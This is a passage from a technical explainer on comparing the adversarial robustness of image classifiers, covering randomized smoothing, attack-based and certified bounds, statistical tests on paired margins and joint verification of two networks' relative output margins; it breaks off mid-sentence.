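Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for networks far too large for most verifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and build a new one that takes a vote. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the base classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

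R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier. Moving the image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues show that this shrinks the leading answer's lead in the vote most when the base classifier's boundaries are flat and perpendicular to the move. In that case Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by d/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by d/σ, so the two meet when d equals R. In the example, a move of 0.64 brings both answers to 50 percent.

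Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate them from samples and use a cautious lower limit for p_A. The guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent, and the number of samples limits how large a radius testers can certify. If σ = 0.5 and every noisy copy gets the same answer, the certified radius at that confidence is about 1.23 with 1,000 samples and about 1.91 with 100,000. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of samples for both models.

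The radius R applies to the smoothed model and guarantees nothing about the base classifier's distance from its own boundary. The exception is the linear case, where smoothing changes no decision and R can reach the true distance. Otherwise, the base classifier may give a wrong answer in a thin region right next to the image. Noisy copies rarely land there, so the region doesn't change the vote, but an attacker facing the base classifier can use it. The smoothed model's accuracy can also differ from the base classifier's. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were right 67 percent of the time with σ = 0.25 and 44 percent with σ = 1.

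### When the bounds settle a comparison

Model A is shown to have the larger boundary distance on an input only if A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. All the bounds must use the same input and norm, and both bounds for a model must refer to the same version of it. Suppose that a tester obtains these figures for two image classifiers in the largest-pixel norm:

| Image | A, proved safe up to | A, smallest flip found | B, proved safe up to | B, smallest flip found |
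|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

On image 1, A's distance is at least 0.030 and B's is at most 0.022, so A's is larger by at least 0.008. On image 2, it is unclear which distance is larger. The attack changed the image more to flip A's prediction than to flip B's, but the true distances could be 0.021 for A and 0.030 for B.

Only two of the four numbers matter for showing that A's distance is larger, so the tester can try to prove a larger safe size for A or find a smaller flip for B. If a longer attack on B finds a flip at 0.018, A's distance is larger, since A is safe up to 0.020. A longer attack on A would not help. The claim also requires no proof about B, which is useful when only A is small enough to verify. Analysing both networks in a single proof can settle some cases that separate bounds leave open.

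Comparing two attack results cannot establish which model is more robust. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking an established model thoroughly and a new candidate with little computation, then rejecting the candidate if its robustness curve is already lower. They are right that more effort can only lower the candidate's curve, but the established model's curve is also an upper bound, so its true curve could be lower still. The shortcut is a sensible way to save computation when the gap is wide, but it only gives an estimate of which model is more robust.

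### How a search can favour one model

A comparison is most plainly unfair when one model is attacked with more effort than the other. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the same attack, Auto-PGD, scored 90.9 percent against the best known results on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26 percent in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. If one team tests its model with the first library and another team uses the second, the second team's model will look more robust even if the two are equally robust.

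A weak attack can also mislead when it is used on both models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on altered images and measured its robustness before and after. A one-step attack exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first round that DeepFool detected. *Adversarial Frontiers* shows a similar problem with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy for Euclidean changes of up to 3 was 20.3 percent under AutoAttack but 15.5 percent under the larger combination of attacks. For another model, the figures were 4.3 and 3.4 percent. AutoAttack thus overstated the first model's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 percentage points and the second's by at least 0.9.

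The choice of norm can reverse the ranking of two models. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under their robustness curves. One model came first in the largest-pixel norm but sixteenth in the Euclidean norm, while another went from sixteenth to third. Converting distances from one norm to the other doesn't help much. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 8/255 in the largest-pixel norm can correspond to any Euclidean distance from 0.03 to 1.74.

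The hardest error to notice comes from masked gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss responds to each pixel. If the slopes are zero or erratic, the attack has no direction to follow and may fail even though the boundary is close. Multiplying all logits by a large number can cause this. If a model's margin on an image is 5, multiplying its logits by 40 raises the margin to 200 and gives each wrong class a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the cross-entropy loss looks flat and the attack makes no progress, even though the boundary has not moved. Rounding pixel values inside the model has a similar effect, because a tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't affect the output. Marro and Lombardi list many defences, including defensive distillation, that looked strong until someone designed a better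 attack.

Masked gradients and weak attacks can only make an upper bound too large. Under the bracketing rule, an inflated upper bound for B may leave the comparison unresolved, but it cannot falsely prove that the input lies farther from A's boundary than from B's. Comparing two attack distances can rank the models wrongly, because either distance may be inflated.

### Checks on an attack

Any change that fools a model gives a valid upper bound on the input's distance from the decision boundary, however the tester found it. A tester can therefore check gradient attacks against one that uses only the model's outputs, such as the Square attack in AutoAttack. If it finds smaller changes than the gradient attacks do, the gradients were misleading. Random noise is a cruder version of the same test. When comparing two models, testers should also try each model on the altered images that fooled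 the other, which takes one run per image. For models with very large logits, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the difference of logits ratio removes the effect of scale.

Another check is to allow changes large enough to replace the whole image. Robust accuracy should then fall to zero for any classifier that uses more than one answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the one-step attack could not reach zero on some datasets, however large the change, which is a fault of the attack. Testers can also double the search budget and see whether the distances keep falling. If the distances have levelled off for only one model, the comparison is premature. Even if they have levelled off for both, the search may be stuck on masked gradients.

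Testers can check the code on a linear classifier, where the formula gives the exact distance, or on the small networks for which Marro and Lombardi published exact distances. They can also compare two methods that should agree. Ngnawé and colleagues used their attack to find the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary, then compared it with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack measured at that perturbation size. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. If a proved safe radius exceeds the size of a perturbation found to change the prediction for the same model and image, either the proof or the attack contains a mistake.

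## Comparing two models' margins over the same inputs

Testers usually want a verdict on a whole test set, which means combining hundreds or thousands of margins. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the inputs before measuring either model.
2. Measure both models on every input in the same way, and keep the two margins together as a pair.
3. Decide how to treat inputs that one or both models get wrong.
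4. Subtract one margin from the other on each input and plot the differences.
5. Summarise the results and estimate how much the summary would vary with a different sample of inputs.

Subtracting one model's margin from the other's only makes sense if both margins have the same unit. The examples below use boundary distances in a single norm unless noted otherwise.

Pairing reduces the number of inputs needed most when the same inputs are hard for both models. If each model's margins have standard deviation s and the correlation between the two models' margins is r, the differences have standard deviation s × √(2(1 − r)). The number of inputs needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of this, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth of the number two unrelated samples would need. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*,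 computed proven distances for 12 small networks that read handwritten digits. The distances correlated strongly between networks on training images but less strongly on test images. Some images whose classification was easy to flip in one network needed a much larger change in another.

### Inputs that a model gets wrong

A tester can give a misclassified input a negative distance, count its distance as zero, or drop it. Wu and Yu (2019) use negative distances in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, so an error far from the boundary counts against the model more than a near miss. With more than two classes, however, crossing that boundary may lead to another wrong answer. Setting the distance to zero matches robust accuracy, which gives no credit for errors. Bosman and colleagues drop misclassified images.

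Dropping errors can bias a comparison. Suppose a tester measures two models on ten images:

| Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | right, distance 0.30 | right, distance 0.40 |
| 4 | right, distance 0.20 | wrong, distance 0.10 |

On the six images that both models get right, B's mean margin is 0.10 higher than A's, but this comparison leaves out the four images on which B does worst. Over all ten images, with errors counted as zero, A's mean is 0.26 and B's is 0.24. If errors count as negative distances instead, B's mean falls to 0.20 and A's lead grows.

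The shared subset is still useful for comparing how stable the models are when both are right. But it leaves out every negative flip, and it can be much smaller than the test set. If two models are each 90 percent accurate, the tester excludes 10 percent of the inputs when their errors coincide and 20 percent when they never do. A report should therefore give four counts: both right, only A right, only B right, and both wrong. Readers can then see how many inputs the tester excluded and which model got them wrong.

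### How distances generate a robustness curve

A histogram of the paired differences shows whether one model leads slightly on most inputs or by a lot on a few. A robustness curve shows how the lead depends on the size of the allowed change. For N inputs, its height at size ε is

S(ε) = (number of inputs the model gets right with boundary distance above ε) / N.

To draw the curve, a tester sorts the distances of the correctly classified inputs. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and drops by 1/N at each distance. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) instead plot the share of errors, which is one minus the curve's height, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*.

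Suppose two models get the same four images right. Model A has boundary distances of 1.0, 1.0, 0.05 and 0.05, and model B has a distance of 0.3 on all four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.525 | 0.3 |
| Smallest distance | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Images with the larger distance | 2 | 2 |

Both curves start at 100 percent. A's falls to 50 percent at 0.05 and stays there until 1.0, while B's stays at 100 percent until 0.3, where it falls to zero and crosses A's. The paired differences, A minus B, are +0.70 twice and −0.25 twice, so a histogram of them has two peaks, and their average of 0.225 is not close to the difference for any image. B is the better choice if realistic changes to the input are around 0.1, and A is better if they are around 0.5.

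The area under the curve equals the mean distance, with misclassified inputs counted as distance zero. A correctly classified input with distance d raises the curve by 1/N from zero to d, so it adds d/N to the area. A's area is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, which is also its mean. Ranking models by area therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance, and it does not show whether their curves cross.

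### Crossing curves in trained models

Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single size of change, five for a handful of sizes, and five examined the whole range. They then drew curves for published CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results in the largest-pixel norm were:

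| Training method | Size 1/255 | Size 4/255 | Size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, on attacked images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss, from a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin maximisation plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin maximisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, although both sizes are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. The figures come from attacks, so a stronger attack could change the perturbation sizes at which the methods switch rank, but it is less likely to eliminate the large gaps. For the ranking at 8/255 to match the one at 1/255, better attacks would have to lower the robust-loss network's score by 19 points more than the adversarially trained network's.

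The curves can cross in any pattern. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of sizes, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every size in the first set and the other at every size in the second. In their construction, inputs lie on a number line, either left of −d or right of d. One classifier's boundary is at −d and the other's is at d, so both classify every input correctly. An input just left of −d is close to the first boundary but more than 2d from the second, so at sizes up to d it lowers only the first classifier's curve. Placing inputs alternately on the two sides, at increasing distances from the nearer boundary, makes the curves cross as often as desired.

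A tester still has to decide which part of the curve matters, and the data set limits that choice. In the German traffic sign data, Risse and colleagues found two images with different labels that differ by only 0.07 in the largest-pixel norm, so no classifier can label both correctly and keep both labels under all changes of up to 0.3. In MNIST the closest such pair differs by 0.88, so robustness at 0.3 is a reasonable goal there. The shape of the curve can also depend on the size of change used in training. For two data sets, the curves of networks trained for robustness at 0.1 bend near 0.1, perhaps because training pushed the boundary just beyond that size and little further.

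### Minimum, mean and median

The minimum margin depends on a single input. It cannot rise as the test set grows, and one mislabelled image can determine it. If misclassified inputs have negative distances, the minimum is negative for any model that makes a mistake. Its main use is in the theory of training. For two classes that a flat boundary can separate, earlier work showed that gradient descent on a linear classifier gradually approaches the boundary with the largest minimum distance.

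Wu and Yu argue that this process harms robustness and that the average distance is a better indicator of robustness. They trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. The minimum distance rose throughout training, while the average fell sharply after the first few epochs (passes through the training data) because the boundary moved closer to most images. They observed the same trade-off in neural networks. They also compared ordinary training with two methods meant to enlarge distances. One limits how fast the network's outputs can change, and the other does this and also rewards a large average margin.

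| MNIST network and training | Average distance | Robust accuracy at 1.0 | Robust accuracy at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ordinary | 0.80 | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| One hidden layer, limited | 1.36 | 80.6% | 34.1% |
| One hidden layer, average margin | 1.41 | 81.0% | 38.4% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 1.01 | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Convolutional, limited | 1.34 | 87.8% | 27.0% |
| Convolutional, average margin | 1.40 | 97.6% | 97.3% |

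Among the networks with one hidden layer, those with a larger average margin have higher robust accuracy. Among the convolutional networks, the ordinary one has the smallest average margin, but its robust accuracy is 60 points higher than the limited one's at a Euclidean change of 2.0. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary convolutional network has an average margin of 0.09 against 0.26, but a robust accuracy of 36.3 percent against 32.5 percent at a change of 0.4.

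The MNIST reversal is weak evidence against using the average, because the figures for the ordinary convolutional network contradict each other. If 87.5 percent of images had distances above 2.0, they alone would contribute at least 0.875 × 2.0 = 1.75 to the mean, far above the reported 1.01. The network misclassifies fewer than 1 percent of images, too few for negative distances to close the gap. Wu and Yu estimated distances by dividing logit gaps by the steepest slope found near each image, which can give values that are much too low. Their attack may also have been too weak, since robust accuracy barely falls as the perturbation size grows from 1.0 to 2.0. More attack steps hardly changed their results, but extra steps don't help when gradients are masked.

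Even with exact distances, a few very stable inputs can dominate an average. Wu and Yu guard against this in training by capping the margin that earns a reward. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show how badly the average can fail for smoothed classifiers. The metric is the mean certified radius, with errors counted as zero. Suppose two classes are equally common. A trivial classifier always answers with the first class, so it is right half the time and no change to the input can alter its answer. A useful classifier gives the right answer on 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 99.9 percent confidence, their average certified radii are:

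| Noisy copies per input | Trivial classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 the trivial classifier stays ahead. Its average certified radius has no upper limit, because more copies always allow a larger radius on the inputs it gets right. Trained models show a milder version of the problem. Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher average radius than plain training on noisy images did worse on hard images. They then achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10 with methods that included discarding hard images during training. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of the share of noisy copies that the base classifier gets right.

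Extreme values affect the median less than the mean. If misclassified inputs count as distance zero, the median distance is the perturbation size at which the robustness curve falls through 50 percent, and the 10th percentile is the size at which it falls through 90 percent. A low percentile describes the fragile inputs without depending on a single image the way the minimum does. Percentiles also work when the search stops at a maximum size. If some distances are recorded only as "more than 2.0", it is still possible to compute a median of 0.4, but not a mean. But in the crossing example, A's median is 0.525, halfway between its two clusters, so the median doesn't show the crossing either.

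### Testing whether a lead could be chance

A paired bootstrap estimates how much a summary would vary with a different sample of inputs. From a test set of N inputs, the tester draws N at random with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The tester computes the difference between the two models' margins on each drawn input and averages these differences. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages. The same method works for a median or for the gap between two robustness curves at a given size.

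A sign test ignores the sizes of the differences. The tester counts the inputs on which each model has the larger margin, leaves out ties, and computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For robust accuracy at one perturbation size, each model either passes or fails on each input, and the sign test becomes the exact McNemar test, which *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses to compare language models. This test counts only the inputs on which one model passes and the other fails. If A alone passes on eight inputs and B alone on two, a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven with probability 112/1,024, or about 11 percent. The tester should choose the perturbation size before seeing the robust accuracy curves, because if the curves cross, the choice of size can change which model does better.

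A signed-rank test uses some information about the size of the differences. It ranks them by absolute size, smallest first, and adds up the ranks of each model's leads. In the crossing example, A's two leads of 0.70 share ranks 3 and 4 and B's two leads of 0.25 share ranks 1 and 2, so the totals are 7 for A and 3 for B. The test checks whether the differences are symmetric around zero, so a small p-value can mean that their distribution is lopsided, even if its mean is zero.

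These methods can disagree on the same data. Suppose B's distance exceeds A's by 0.01 on 99 images, and A's exceeds B's by 2 on one image.

| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired bootstrap of the mean | variation in A's average lead | lead of 0.0101, interval from −0.01 to +0.05 |
| Sign test | which model leads more often | B leads on 99 of 100 images |
| Signed-rank test | symmetry of the differences around zero | rank totals of 4,950 for B and 100 for A |

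Model A has the larger mean margin because of one image. About 37 percent of bootstrap samples leave that image out, and B has the larger mean in all of them. The bootstrap interval for the difference in means includes zero, which correctly shows that A's lead is unreliable. However, resampling can't reveal the effect of an extreme image that isn't in the test set.

In 11 of the 12 digit networks that Bosman and colleagues examined, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve and a few values are much larger than the rest. For such data, a tester can compare the logarithms, so that each difference reflects a ratio of distances and the largest values have less influence. Only positive distances have logarithms, so this again leaves out errors. Most of the networks trained to resist attacks did not follow the log-normal pattern, so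 the tester should plot the distances before choosing a method.

### Two models or two training methods

All these tests treat the two models as fixed. *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026), a paper on personalised recommendations, notes that a paired bootstrap over test items does not measure how much retraining the models would change the results. This doesn't matter to a buyer choosing between two finished models, but a researcher who wants to show that one training method is better than another needs several models trained with each method.

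Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, show how large this variation can be. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They stopped training each network at about 99.4 percent accuracy and tried to certify its answers on the same 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. Certified accuracy at an input change of 0.007 averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a two-class task with photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the size of the change.

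Some of the variation may come from the verifier, which had five minutes per image, because some networks may be easier to verify than others. Some may also come from the choice of perturbation size. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6 to 22.3 percent between 0.006 and 0.008, and where a curve is this steep, a small shift in distances changes the score a lot. The networks' scores on one half of the images closely matched their scores on the other half, so many of the gaps would be statistically significant in a bootstrap over images. That would show real differences between these particular networks, but not between training methods, because all ten were trained with the same one.

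A two-sided permutation test on paired runs needs at least six pairs to give a p-value below 5 percent. The test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how many combinations are at least as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs give eight combinations. Even if all three differences favour the same model, two of the eight are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 25 percent. In *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), the test never reached significance with three runs, even for a text-classification improvement whose bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20 percentage points.

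### How many inputs a comparison needs

A non-significant result can mean that the models are alike or that the test set is too small. To show that they are alike, a tester declares in advance the largest difference that would not matter, here called the tolerance, and checks whether a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many items this takes when the score is right or wrong. For an 80 percent chance of success when the true difference is zero,

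n = (2.49 × sd / tolerance)², with sd = √(share of items that only one model gets right).

The number of test items needed depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong, not directly on how hard the test is. For typical compressed models and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, Singh calculates 2,164 items for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 749 for GPQA, a harder science test on which compressed models diverge less from their originals. Without pairing, MMLU would need 7,727. Across the 11 test families, pairing cuts the number needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number, and any true difference between the models raises it further.

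The same formula applies to margins if sd is the standard deviation of the paired differences and the tolerance is in the margin's unit. If the differences have long tails, a few inputs largely determine their standard deviation, so an estimate from a small pilot sample may be far too low.

### Whether continuous scores need fewer test items

In principle, comparing margins can reveal a difference with far fewer items than comparing accuracy, because every item contributes, not only those whose answers change. Suppose an update lowers the output margin by 0.1 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that about 5 percent of items fall within each one-logit band near the boundary. Accuracy then falls by about 0.05 × 0.1, or half a percentage point, while roughly 2 percent of answers change between right and wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the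 usual 5 percent level, a tester needs about (2.8 × sd / difference)² items, which is about 200 for margins and 6,300 for accuracy.

Experiments with language models support part of this argument. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and checked how often small models correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better large model. At small scales, the average probability of the correct answer predicted the better collection at least as well as accuracy did. On two programming tests, it raised the share of correct predictions from about chance to 80 percent. But the probability gap between the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer, an output margin in probabilities, mostly performed like accuracy. None of the scores improved predictions on two mathematics tests. As the small models approached the size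 of the large ones, accuracy became a better predictor than the probability of the correct answer.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared each benchmark's usual score with the negative log probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each kind of score, they divided the spread between models by the random variation in one model's score late in training. Switching from the usual score to the log-probability score raised this ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of programming problems and from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of school mathematics problems. On 90 percent of the benchmarks, the switch also improved predictions of which model would be better. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the share of correct predictions fell from 73.3 to 72.7 percent. When they used small models to forecast a large model's score on SQuAD,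 a reading test, the relative error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

Magnusson and colleagues measure savings in training computation, and Heineman and colleagues measure noise between stages of training, which a larger test set would not remove. Neither result measures how many test items a continuous score saves. The score must also relate to the task. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a model's loss on general text, though continuous, poorly predicts its performance on specific tests.

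For output margins, greater sensitivity also brings a risk of false alarms. If an update only shrinks all logits by a few percent, a test on a few hundred raw margins could easily show a significant drop, so the tester has to correct for scale first.

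## Proving that one model's margin exceeds another's around an input

A paired test over a thousand images compares two models at only a thousand points. The model with the larger margin on an image may have the smaller one on a slightly altered copy, and nobody can test every possible copy. A proof can cover all of them. *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that looks for such a proof, one image at a time. If it succeeds, one network has the larger margin on every copy altered by up to a stated amount, and it is right on every such copy that the other network gets right.

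### The relative output margin

Call the two networks F and G. They must accept the same inputs and choose among the same options, but their weights and architectures can differ. Baninajjar and colleagues define a network's margin between the correct option i and a rival j as the ratio of their probabilities, pᵢ / pⱼ. The relative output margin is F's ratio divided by G's on the same input. Suppose the input is a handwritten 3 that resembles an 8:

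| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 8 | Ratio | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 2.89 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.10 |

The relative output margin of F with respect to G is 18 / 3 = 6. The logarithm of each ratio is the network's logit gap between the two options, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total. Dividing one ratio by another subtracts their logarithms, so

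ln(relative output margin) = gap_F(x) − gap_G(x).

In the example this is 2.89 − 1.10 = 1.79, the logarithm of 6. A positive value means F favours the correct option over this rival more strongly than G does.

The local relative output margin extends the comparison from one input to a region. It is the set of relative output margins for all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ. If the smallest logarithm in this set is positive, F has the larger gap on every image in the region.

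### Finding the smallest difference

For each rival option, the method tries to solve this problem:

minimise gap_F(x) − gap_G(x), where

1. no pixel of x differs from the original image by more than δ,
2. F computes its logits from x, layer by layer, and
3. G computes its logits from the same x.

The ReLUs make this hard. A ReLU causes no difficulty if its input z keeps the same sign throughout the region. Suppose instead that z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The method then lets the output y take any value that satisfies

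y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. For l = −1 and u = 1, the last inequality is y ≤ (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows any value from 0 to 0.5.

All the constraints are now linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the minimum. The relaxed problem includes every behavior of the real networks and some that are impossible for them, so its minimum is never above the true one. A positive result therefore proves that the first model's margin exceeds the second's everywhere in the region around the input. A negative result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be negative or the triangle relaxation may just be too loose. To get an upper bound on the difference, the tester swaps the networks, solves again and reverses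 the sign.

If the minimum is positive for every rival, F correctly classifies every image in the region that G classifies correctly. On any such image, G's gap over each rival is positive, and F's gap is larger, so it is positive too. Handwritten digits have ten classes, so the proof requires nine minimisations. If the minimum is negative for even one rival, F might choose that rival on an image that G classifies correctly.

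If another verifier has already proved G right throughout the region, this result extends the same guarantee to F. On its own, the result doesn't show that F is right at any input.

### Why the networks must share an input

Finding the range of each network's gap separately and subtracting is simpler, but it can give loose bounds because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, F's gap is 2 + x, and G's gap is 1 + x. The difference is 1 for every x. Taken separately, F's gap runs from 1 to 3 and G's from 0 to 2, so subtraction gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 and an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3. The lower bound pairs F at x = −1 with G at x = 1, and the upper bound pairs F at x = 1 with G at x = −1.

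Analyzing the two models separately gives valid bounds, but they are never tighter than the true joint range. Baninajjar and colleagues compared the two approaches on networks and their compressed versions. The table gives average bounds for MNIST images on the original network's gap minus the compressed network's gap.

| Compressed network | δ | Separate bounds | Joint bounds | Range narrower by |
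|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.001 | −0.49 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 98.7% |
| Pruned | 0.001 | 1.42 to 2.39 | 1.88 to 1.94 | 93.3% |
| Distilled | 0.001 | −19.46 to −18.12 | −19.24 to −18.34 | 32.8% |
| Quantised | 0.01 | −5.17 to 5.20 | −0.65 to 0.68 | 87.2% |
| Pruned | 0.01 | −3.14 to 6.84 | 1.06 to 2.64 | 84.2% |
| Distilled | 0.01 | −26.00 to −12.37 | −23.92 to −14.50 | 30.9% |

For pruned networks at 0.01, joint analysis raises the average lower bound from −3.14 to 1.06, enough to give a proof on a typical image where there was none before. The bounds vary widely between images, so a positive average does not guarantee a positive bound on each one. Across both image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, joint analysis narrowed the range by 7.0 to 98.7 percent. It helped least with distilled networks, probably because they have little in common with their originals. Each distilled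 network has a single layer of 20 neurons, while the original has seven layers of 200, so their gaps are less likely to rise and fall together.

Joint analysis still gives somewhat loose bounds, because only the shared input links the networks. Suppose F and G are identical and contain a ReLU whose input z can lie between −1 and 1. At z = 0, the relaxed problem allows this ReLU to output 0 in F and 0.5 in G. The solver then finds a nonzero difference even though the networks are identical. Larger regions contain more ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive, which helps explain why the joint range for quantised networks widened from about 0.01 to 1.33 as δ rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

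### Chains of models

Results for successive versions of a model can be combined. If F's gap exceeds G's throughout a region, and G's exceeds that of a third network H, then

gap_F − gap_H = (gap_F − gap_G) + (gap_G − gap_H),

so min(gap_F − gap_H) ≥ min(gap_F − gap_G) + min(gap_G − gap_H) > 0.

Lower bounds of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore guarantee that F's gap exceeds H's by at least 0.5. An engineer who has checked each update against the version before it doesn't need to compare the newest version with the oldest. All the proofs must cover the same region around the same image. A direct comparison of F with H may give a higher bound, because the smallest differences in the two steps can occur at different points in the region.

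### Three networks with the same certified accuracy

Baninajjar and colleagues also compared three MNIST networks that are not compressed versions of one another. One had no adversarial training, and the other two were trained against changes of up to 0.1 and 0.3. The sample was the first 100 test images, excluding any that a network misclassified. The middle columns give the share of images on which the method proved, at δ = 0.001, that the row's network has larger margins than the column's.

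| Network | Larger than undefended | Larger than trained at 0.1 | Larger than trained at 0.3 | Certified accuracy at 0.001 | Certified accuracy at 0.01 | Certified accuracy at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0% | 1% | 100% | 89% | 17% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 57% | – | 20% | 100% | 99% | 29% |
| Trained at 0.3 | 57% | 42% | – | 100% | 99% | 87% |

At a change of 0.001, certified accuracy is 100 percent for all three networks, but the network trained at 0.3 has provably larger margins than the one trained at 0.1 on 42 percent of images. The reverse holds on 20 percent, and the method could prove neither on the remaining 38 percent. Certified accuracy separates these two networks only at the largest of the three changes, where it is 87 percent for one and 29 percent for the other.

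If every network is provably right on every copy altered by up to 0.001, then each is right whenever any other is, on all the images. The paper describes the 42 percent as the share of images on which the network trained at 0.3 is right whenever the network trained at 0.1 is, which understates what certification had already shown. For alterations of this size, the relative margins show which network has the larger logit gaps but add nothing about decisions.

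Those gaps gave the right order for the larger changes but predicted the size of the differences between networks poorly. The network trained at 0.1 leads on 57 percent of images and the undefended one on none, yet their certified accuracies at 0.04 differ by only 12 points. The two adversarially trained networks lead on 42 and 20 percent of images, and their certified accuracies differ by 58 points. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound, so the true differences at 0.04 may be smaller or larger.

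The regions in the margin comparison are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the training sizes suggest, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so a region limited to changes of that size contains no other 8-bit image. A change of 0.04 is about ten steps.

Computation limits both the sample and the size of the networks. The experiments ran on a laptop with eight processor cores, and the reported times are for the compressed networks, which were the study's main interest. In those tests the original network usually had a larger margin than its pruned and quantised versions, and often a smaller one than its distilled versions.

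| Comparison with the original | Time per image, δ = 0.001 | Time per image, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pruned or quantised | 15.0 s | 18.3 s |
| MNIST, distilled | 6.7 s | 6.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, pruned or quantised | 33.1 s | 43.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 15.0 s | 18.1 s |

At 15 seconds per image, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would take about 42 hours.

### When one network is a rescaled copy of the other

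A simple test shows how much a one-way proof can support. Let F be a copy of G with all its logits doubled. The two networks make the same decision on every input, so neither is more robust. But F's gap is always twice G's, and the difference between them is

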